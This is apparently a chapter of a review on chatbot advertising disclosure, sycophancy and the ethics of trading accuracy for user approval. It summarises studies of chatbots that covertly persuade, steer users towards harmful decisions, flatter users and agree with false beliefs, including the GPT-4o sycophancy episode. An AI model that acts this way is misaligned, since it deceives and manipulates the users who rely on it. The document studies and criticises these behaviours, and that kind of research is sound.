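A label may still protect users who ignore it if it changes where developers put ads. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 judgements of chatbot answers that differed only in the position of an ad. Marking the ad as sponsored shifted people's preference towards placing it at the end, outside the answer. Developers who want people to like their answers therefore have less reason to put ads inside them if the ads must be labelled. People were comparing positions, though, so their judgements do not show how much a label changes users' trust.

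### Revealing what the system is trying to do

A "Sponsored" label tells users that someone paid, but not how hard the system will try to persuade them. More specific disclosures have done better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence while hiding that aim. Some saw no notice, and some saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. Others saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

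Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw only the AI label, and 6.3 among those who saw the instructions. The AI label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The chatbot had no access to what each participant had seen, so unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, it could not argue harder to compensate. A company that controlled both the notice and the chatbot could make the chatbot argue harder.

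In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) flagged manipulation during the conversation. They recruited 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used DISARM, an interface that showed a warning after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, a tag appeared under each manipulative reply, and clicking on it revealed the manipulative wording, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

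Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the flags and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction and a difference of half a standard deviation. Participants who saw the flags also trusted the chatbot's good intentions much less (0.84 standard deviations lower), while their ratings of its capability fell less (0.52). Since the chatbot was capable but hostile, trust in its intentions was the right kind to lose. Their intention to act on its advice also fell by 0.52 standard deviations, so some people who had become suspicious were still prepared to follow it.

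Trust in AI assistants in general fell whether or not people saw the flags. Smith and colleagues measured it before the conversation and again after telling both groups what the chatbot had been doing, so the experiment cannot show whether flags alone would have lowered it. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had seen the flags. That spillover is hard to justify, because one rigged chatbot is weak evidence about other assistants.

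The flags were also unusually accurate, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. For now, an interface like this needs the cooperation of the chatbot's operator, who may have something to hide.

In both experiments every chatbot had an agenda, so neither shows whether disclosure helps people tell a system that serves their interests from one that doesn't. Less persuasion is also not always better. The policy chatbot used facts and evidence, and some of the people it failed to persuade may have dismissed good arguments because of their source.

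### Covert persuasion in everyday use

People who worry about hidden motives often assume that covert influence is powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured its effect in conditions close to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

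The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, those shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert campaign was limited mainly by how rarely basic income came up. Participants had at least ten conversations a week, but the subject came up in only two or three over the eight weeks, and for 40% of the group it never did. Even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes would have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations, so a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

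The groups differed in how much they discussed the subject, as well as in how openly the chatbot argued, so the result does not mean that disclosing an aim makes persuasion stronger. It also offers little reassurance to the person booking a holiday. A chatbot with a political agenda has to wait for a relevant topic to come up, whereas a request for a hotel immediately gives a chatbot the chance to promote one.

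### When honesty lowers trust

People who disclose that they used AI can lose others' trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people, such as a professor grading students' work, who either disclosed using AI or did not mention it. Disclosure lowered trust, whether it was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

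Such a loss of trust may be a failure or a correction, depending on what people believed beforehand. A student who assumed that the professor had read every essay closely has good reason to trust the grades less after learning that software did most of the work. But if the professor checked each grade and the marking was as good as before, a large drop in trust would be a mistake. Schilke and Reimann's results show that trust fell, but judging whether it fell by the right amount would also require measuring how good the work was.

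In *Ads that Talk Back*, participants found answers containing undisclosed ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, participants found it less trustworthy. This loss of trust looks more like a correction, because they had given the answers with undisclosed ads credibility that those answers did not deserve.

Disclosure could also lower trust more than is warranted. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an ad lowered trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral, even though users had asked for that kind of product. If the ad had no effect on the rest of the answer, users who came to doubt the whole answer were worse calibrated than before.

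In either case, an honest company puts itself at a disadvantage to a competitor that stays silent. If disclosure is voluntary, the companies with the most to disclose have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of persuasive intent to be binding and open to audit.

### What companies promise about advertising

Advertising in chatbots grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February, for US adults on its Free and Go plans. By the end of August, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

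OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", which in the hotel example means that w is zero. It also promises that ads will be labelled and visually separate from answers, and that advertisers will not see conversations. OpenAI does, however, match ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user's settings allow, to past chats. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the software that selects ads runs separately from the system that writes replies.

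Separate software closes the most direct route for bias, but users cannot see whether revenue affects how the company trains the model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to prioritize accuracy over profit if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI's promise rules this out if the company keeps it, but users cannot check whether it does.

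Some of OpenAI's commitments were explicitly temporary. During the initial test, it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI lists the independence of its answers among the things that "will always remain true".

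In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". One would expect that result if the answers were as independent as before, but also if users could not tell whether they were, so it is weak evidence about whether users' trust is warranted.

Other companies handle advertising differently. As *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises their policies, Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI-generated overviews in its search results, and Microsoft separates paid ads from Copilot's own response. Anthropic promises that its chatbot, Claude, will carry no ads or unrequested product placements, and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

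These promises mostly concern what appears on a screen, so they fit less well when an assistant does the buying. About 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI assistance in December 2025, according to figures that Salvi and colleagues cite. If an agent books a room itself, there may be no list of results in which to label the sponsored one. A useful promise would have to cover how the agent chooses and whether anyone pays the developer for the sale.

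### Loyalty, or no conflict at all

Lawyers and doctors owe duties to the people they serve, so disclosing a conflict of interest does not free them to act as they please. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes a similar duty for technology companies. People who entrust a company with their data become vulnerable to it, so the company should not use that data or design its products in ways that conflict with their best interests. Under such a duty, the holiday assistant's developer would be at fault for favouring hotel B even if a notice on the screen mentioned the commission.

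Khan and Pozen (2019) object, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders. If a company depends on advertising, loyalty to users may conflict with its whole business model, and a vague legal duty could make the company look trustworthy without changing much. They prefer reforms aimed at the business model.

In the hotel example, disclosure leaves w unchanged but warns the user that it may not be zero. A duty of loyalty requires w to be zero, but someone then has to detect a small bias in a model's rankings. Removing the commission sets C to zero, so nobody has to measure w. Removal is by far the easiest remedy to verify because payments leave records.

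Removing ads also means replacing the revenue they bring in. OpenAI argues that ads help pay for free access, and it lets people avoid them by subscribing or by accepting fewer free messages. The economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* suggests that, compared with a service funded only by subscriptions, advertising benefits some users of fully ad-supported plans but leaves users of ad-free and partly ad-supported plans worse off. If only subscribers can avoid the conflict of interest, people who can't afford to subscribe will still face it.

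A flat fee would avoid much of this trade-off for an assistant that books hotels. If every hotel paid the developer £20, the fee would add the same amount to every hotel's score, and the assistant would pick hotel A whatever the value of w. The developer would still gain by persuading people to travel when they would rather stay at home, but it would have no reason to send them to the wrong hotel.

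## Do designs that please users make AI systems less accurate?

A booking assistant with no advertisers or commissions can still mislead users if its developer trained it to win their approval. Most people like to hear that they are right, so the assistant may tell them they are right when they are wrong. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when independent judgement would serve them better.

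### How training on approval can reward agreement

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text and then adjust its behaviour, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

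Suppose a user writes, "I've had a cold for a week, so I need antibiotics." The correct answer, that antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds, is unwelcome. Telling the user to ask a doctor for some would be agreeable but wrong. If the reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for agreeing with the user, the correct answer scores higher. Raising the reward for agreement to 3 points makes the agreeable answer score higher, even though correctness still earns 2.

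In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how a gap between two answers' scores changes how often an assistant gives each one. They use the standard Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer that scores d points higher than another is preferred in a share 1/(1 + e^−d) of comparisons, so 73% of raters prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher. Training multiplies the odds that the assistant gives the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by e^(βd), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. The table applies this to the two answers about the cold, with β = 2 and an assistant that gives the agreeable answer 20% of the time before training.

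| | Agreement earns 1 point | Agreement earns 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the correct answer | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the agreeable answer | 1 | 3 |
| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | 27% | 73% |
| Assistant gives it before training | 20% | 20% |
| Assistant gives it after training | 3% | 65% |

The same training procedure nearly eliminates the wrong answer in one case and makes it more than three times as common in the other. The result also depends on how often the assistant gave the agreeable answer before training. If it did so only once in 1,000 times, the larger reward for agreement would raise that to about seven in 1,000. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely safe from this effect if it is already very likely to give the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

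Human raters seem to favour agreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as when chatbot users press a thumbs-up button. They do not test this.

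A reward model may not favour agreement even if raters mildly prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose that in nine pairs of answers out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, but in the tenth it is so bad that 99% reject it. Agreeable answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average score is slightly lower than that of the other answers because the one strong rejection lowers the average more than the nine mild preferences raise it.

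Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a model generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, it became more sycophantic on those questions as the number of answers grew, and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimising for approval therefore improved accuracy on most of these questions and reduced it on a large minority.

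### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. More seriously, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

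The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the antibiotics example, this would be like cutting the reward for a correct answer from 2 points to 0.5 while agreement still earned 1. The agreeable answer would then score higher, even though nobody had decided to increase the reward for agreement.

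OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the buttons. OpenAI released the model because automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the users' approval helped to hide the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' response, which it later described as the wrong decision.

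OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user tests look favourable. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover they had bad advice, but some may never find out. For example, someone advised to take antibiotics for a cold may recover anyway and stay satisfied with the advice.

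### What people think of an assistant that disagrees

The GPT-4o episode suggests that people can approve of a less reliable model, but OpenAI published no figures showing by how much. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured accuracy and approval for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

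The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to point out errors and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm what was reasonable in the user's view before gently raising a concern. The strongly sycophantic version had to agree even when it had doubts, and could never say the user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

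| Version | Right on neutral exam questions | Right after repeated challenges | Accepted the user's assumptions | Cleared both sides of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The instructions barely changed what the model could answer when no user expressed a view (first column). For the second column, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to 3,160 factual questions in support of an incorrect view. The third covers requests for personal advice and similar messages. For the last, the model read 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side. The figure is the share of disputes in which it told both parties they were not at fault.

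The drop in accuracy depends heavily on how long the user persists. In a gentler test, where the user only questioned the first answer, the model wrongly changed it in 4.2% of cases in the objective version and 15.4% in the strongly sycophantic one. In the harsher test, the simulated user argued for incorrect views, so a model that never changed its answer would do well. Real users are sometimes right, and the results do not show which version would best recognise a sound correction.

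Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people to discuss three contested proposals (stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the four versions of the assistant. Afterwards participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. They found the objective version less respectful than each of the others, by 0.7 to 0.8 points after statistical adjustment, and less satisfying, by about 0.5 to 0.6. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline, even though it was right 82% of the time under pressure, compared with 60% for the baseline.

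However, participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, since they discussed matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy tests. They may also have been reacting to the objective version's manner. It was instructed to be respectful, but also to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and flag flawed assumptions even when nobody asked. An assistant that disagreed just as often in a kinder tone might have scored better, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone.

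The two sycophantic versions also did not get significantly higher ratings than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust, possibly because the baseline was already agreeable enough for most people. If so, a developer could remove the most extreme agreement without losing much approval, but the baseline's 40% error rate under pressure would remain.

The effects on participants' opinions were modest. Participants changed their rating of the proposal in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, but the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correcting for multiple tests. A little less confidence may be a good result on a contested question, but people evidently don't reward an assistant for it.

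A second group of 198 people each wrote two emails, one to complain about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the assistant's feedback. People who used the objective version added about 15 words per email, while those who used the mildly sycophantic one added about 7. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by an AI that was not told which version each person had used. These were easy tasks that people could do well without candid criticism. But Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

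### Advice about personal conflicts

An assistant can also be too agreeable about a user's conduct, where there is seldom a fact to look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in a preprint with two experiments. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

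They first tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This is weak evidence that the models favour users, because they had to choose between two verdicts. Random choice would have sided with the writer half the time, and a model that was merely bad at moral judgement could produce the same result as one that favoured users. Better evidence comes from general requests for advice, where the models endorsed what people had done or planned to do far more often than human advisers did.

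In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and half to a version instructed to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the second, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

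People still preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its capability 8% more and its integrity 9% more. In Manzini and colleagues' terms, agreement raised both competence trust and alignment trust, though the flattering chatbot was no more capable than the other one.

Neither chatbot deserved much trust, because each one's verdict was fixed before the participant described the conflict. The experiment therefore compares flattery with condemnation, and some of the difference may come from people resenting unearned criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition to test this, and they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair comparison hard to design. Nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' conflicts, so the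 experiment can show that flattery changed people's judgement but not that it made their judgement worse.

The other two experiments partly fill that gap. About 1,600 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum where the community had blamed the writer. They then read one reply that either supported or criticised them. The effects were larger here. Supportive replies made participants feel 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and reduced their willingness to make amends by 1 to 1.5 points. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read support. If the forum was right about who was to blame, the supportive replies made participants' judgements worse.

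Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore not protect people from this kind of influence. Participants were also poor at recognising the influence, and some described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest. The more objective an adviser seemed, the more its flattery affected them.

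### When warmth costs accuracy

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of some replies, and found that a warm style did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a friendly manner is harmless if the content stays the same. But a developer who trains a model to be friendlier may change the content without meaning to.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with GPT-4o and four smaller open models. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep their exact meaning and accuracy. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. No step rewarded agreement or used anyone's approval.

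The warmer models made more mistakes on every type of question. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is closer to the worse cases than to the typical one.

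The gap in errors between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Users who were both upset and mistaken were among the least likely to get an accurate answer, even though they needed one most.

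Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Any additional training can damage a model, so they also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. A warm model could therefore pass such tests and still tell a sad user that the Earth is flat, so developers who depend on these tests could miss the problem.

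The cause is less clear. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so a model that learns from human writing may have learned that kind words and convenient falsehoods go together. Training it to be warm would then also make it more likely to say false things. The effect may also depend on how the model is made warm. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm instead of training them, accuracy tended to fall by less, and the effect varied more between models and tasks.

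### When users notice

Users who like an AI system's flattery in a first conversation may stop liking it once they see a pattern. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. They read part of this material and used keyword counts to estimate how common each theme was.

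Some people had devised sensible tests. One deliberately submitted weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them anyway. Others asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed with their wording, or compared ChatGPT with other chatbots. Planting a known error is the best of these methods. It resembles the evaluations that Jacovi and colleagues ask for, which an untrustworthy system could not pass. Comparing chatbots is a weaker test, because the harsher one is not necessarily right.

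Some users who detected sycophancy wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and some learned to skip the compliments. Others moved to a competing product or stopped using AI for personal matters. One user, who had pursued a project because of ChatGPT's praise, lost all motivation after learning that it habitually flattered people. This reaction is to be expected when people discover that their trust was unwarranted, and they can also stop trusting praise that was deserved.

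Many others defended the behaviour. People dealing with trauma, depression or isolation said that ChatGPT's affirmation had helped them, and a mental health practitioner argued that it offered real validation. By the keyword counts, roughly 10% of discussions expressed positive sentiment and 9% negative. These figures are rough, and they don't show how many ordinary users notice the behaviour, because the search terms selected people who were already discussing flattery or agreement.

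Noshin and colleagues also cite experiments in which sycophancy from a very friendly chatbot lowered trust because the combination seemed fake. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. Their figures imply that flattery raised trust in a chatbot's integrity by about 0.6 points when its style was neutral but hardly at all when it was warm. That difference was only just significant. Developers who want approval therefore have some reason to avoid excessive flattery, but the flattery that remains will be the kind that people don't notice.

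### Approval and engagement

Approval is what people say about a system, and engagement is how much they use it. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured only whether participants said they would return.

Naveed and Fain measured behaviour by counting the exchanges in each conversation. Participants averaged 3.6 exchanges per discussion with the objective version and 3.3 with the strongly sycophantic one, and the differences between the four versions were not significant. The people who liked the objective version least still talked to it for just as long. But participants were paid to hold a conversation of limited length, and the study did not record whether anyone would have come back the next day, so it is not evidence for or against the idea that flattery keeps people using a product for months.

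A design can increase use without flattering the user. ChatGPT often ended its answers with an offer to do something more, and some of the Reddit users took this as an attempt to prolong the conversation. One user with health anxiety said these offers worsened a spiral of questions about illness. Even if every answer in such an exchange were accurate, continuing it could leave the user worse off.

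This distinction matters most for companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for friendship and romantic intimacy. Suppose a user says goodnight and the companion replies that it will be lonely, or hints that it has a secret to share. The reply might lengthen the session, but a benchmark of factual questions would not detect this. A user who finds the reply clingy might approve of it less but still spend more time on the app. To catch such tactics, a developer would have to record what happens when users try to leave, and later ask them whether they were glad they stayed.

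The Reddit users also worried about dependence. By the same rough keyword count, about 1.4% of discussions mentioned addiction in connection with sycophancy, and users thought people who were lonely or unwell were most at risk. These impressions cannot show whether flattery causes heavy use or whether people in distress both use chatbots more and value affirmation more.

### Whether an assistant can be both warm and accurate

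Sycophancy persisted a year after the GPT-4o episode. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where an unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time. When its feedback on a piece of work differed after users said they really liked it, the new feedback was more favourable in 95% of cases. These results come from one small model, and OpenAI has since released newer ones, so they do not show how the best models of 2026 behave. The fault was not a lack of knowledge, since a page of instructions raised the same model's accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%.

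Kindness and agreement are separate qualities, and the antibiotics example shows why a developer should reward them separately. The AI system could give a third answer, that a week of coughing is miserable but antibiotics won't help. If kindness earns 1.5 points, this answer scores 3.5 and beats the agreeable answer's 3. But the agreeable answer can also be kind, which raises its score to 4.5. Adding kindness therefore doesn't help the truthful answer win as long as agreement earns more points than truth.

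Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement whenever the user's belief is false. In the example, a penalty of 1 point would cancel the agreeable answer's lead, and the assistant would keep giving that answer 20% of the time, as it did before training. Their method is meant only to stop training from making sycophancy worse, while changing everything else as little as possible. A penalty of 2 points would cut the share of agreeable answers to 3%. In either case the kind answers would keep their 1.5 points, so the assistant could still learn to be warm without becoming more sycophantic.

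Detecting when an answer agrees with a false belief is difficult. Users often imply their views, and an answer can endorse them through what it leaves out. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

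Models can already write answers that are both warm and critical. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o tell people, in the tone of a close friend, that they were in the wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of honest disagreement from people who are good at it, such as skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities across the full range of questions people ask.

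Making an AI system more accurate may hurt it commercially. A developer who made Naveed and Fain's objective instructions the default could expect user satisfaction to fall by about 0.6 points out of five. A gentler version that corrected people just as often might recover some of that loss. Naveed and Fain recommend testing accuracy, agreement and tone within the same conversation to find out.

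## Is it wrong to raise trust or engagement at the expense of accuracy?

Suppose a company tests two versions of an AI writing tutor. One shows a student where the main argument of her essay fails, and the other calls the same essay excellent. Students rate the flattering version higher and come back to it more often, so the company releases it.

Many people would feel that the company has done something wrong, but it is harder to say what, because the students enjoy the product and nobody forces them to use it. A critic could argue that the company deceives them, manipulates them, misuses power they have given it, or leaves them worse off. These charges rest on different premises, so a design that avoids one can still be open to another.

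### Deception

1. The praise leads the student to believe that her essay is good.
2. The company knows that the tutor praises weak essays too.
3. It is wrong to knowingly cause false beliefs in people who depend on you for the truth, unless you have a strong reason.
4. So it is wrong to release the flattering version.

The case against raising trust at the expense of accuracy has to cover the impression a design creates as well as its wording. The company could make every sentence true by having the tutor praise the student's vocabulary, which is good, and leave out the essay's argument. The student would still come away thinking the essay was sound. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true.

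The company might also say that it never meant to mislead anyone. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) would still count some designs as deceptive, including unintentional ones that make a machine seem to have a self. But people don't usually call an honest mistake deception, so it is better to judge the company by what it knew. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy, so carelessness is a fairer charge there than deceit. A company that has compared two versions and picked the flattering one can't claim that it didn't know.

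The premise that causing false beliefs is wrong has familiar exceptions, such as telling a friend that you love an ugly present. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), rules out even these white lies, partly because Claude's position and influence differ from those of any human. This is a good reason, because a friend who overpraises an essay misleads one person, who probably allows for the friendship, while a popular AI tutor that does the same misleads many students who think it is impartial.

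The deception argument is weakest when users know that the system is simulating. Bhat and Long, in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, object to simulated typing and an affirming tone because they make a system seem to understand when it doesn't. But many users know that nobody is typing. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) treats users as active participants in their own deception, and expresses hope that noticing this will help them withdraw from it. A user who knowingly plays along holds no false belief, so the deception argument doesn't apply, though the design may still influence them.

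### Manipulation

1. The praise changes what the student believes and does by a route that bypasses her reasons.
2. Influencing people in this way is wrong unless something justifies it.
3. A rise in return visits does not justify it.
4. So it is wrong to release the flattering version.

The answer depends on what "bypasses" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. If bypassing reason means doing what people imagine subliminal advertising does, the tutor doesn't do it, because the student infers from the praise that she can hand the essay in. Trickery fits the tutor better, since it covers leading someone into a faulty state of mind, such as pride in a bad essay. Pressure fits a companion app that tells a departing user it will be lonely,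 though the app may hide nothing.

The most useful definition of manipulation for AI comes from the philosopher Michael Klenk, whom the encyclopedia also discusses. He says a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to that person. By this definition, a company is manipulating students if it releases whichever version brings them back without asking whether the praise reflects the quality of their essays, even if it never meant to trick anyone.

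The aim behind an influence matters too. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent may tell a user to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer wants them to comply with its rules. The user sees the same message either way. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. A rehabilitation robot that sticks to comfortable exercises so that the patient keeps using it fails to serve the patient's goals, even if the patient does every exercise willingly.

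Designers can't justify every kind of influence on people by saying that some influence is unavoidable, though they sometimes argue this way, since a tutor must have some tone and a screen must have some layout. The encyclopedia makes this point against a similar defence of "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival candidate out of the door.

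Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. It may be justified, for example, when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts everyday kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. On this broad definition, an AI tutor that reassures a nervous student before criticising her essay may be manipulating her harmlessly. That defends the tutor's kind tone, but it doesn't justify telling her that a flawed essay is excellent.

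### The power that trust gives

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. Nobody can look after everything they value alone, so people leave some of it in the care of others. They also leave others some discretion over how to care for it, and anyone in a position to care for a thing can usually harm it. Her account suggests an argument against the tutor:

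1. A student who trusts the tutor gives the company power over her learning and some discretion in using it.
2. Whoever invites this kind of trust in a worthwhile activity ought to use the power to look after what the other person has entrusted.
3. The company uses it to increase return visits at the expense of her learning.
4. So the company wrongs the student, whether or not she ever finds out.

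The company could reply that the student is a customer and that it never offered her goodwill. Baier's example of a shopkeeper shows why this is only partly convincing. Customers rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, but they may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least where this doesn't conflict with profit. Trust in a business can therefore be real but limited. In the tutor's case there is a conflict, because honest criticism would cost the company money. But by selling the product as a tutor, the company invites students to expect criticism when they need it.

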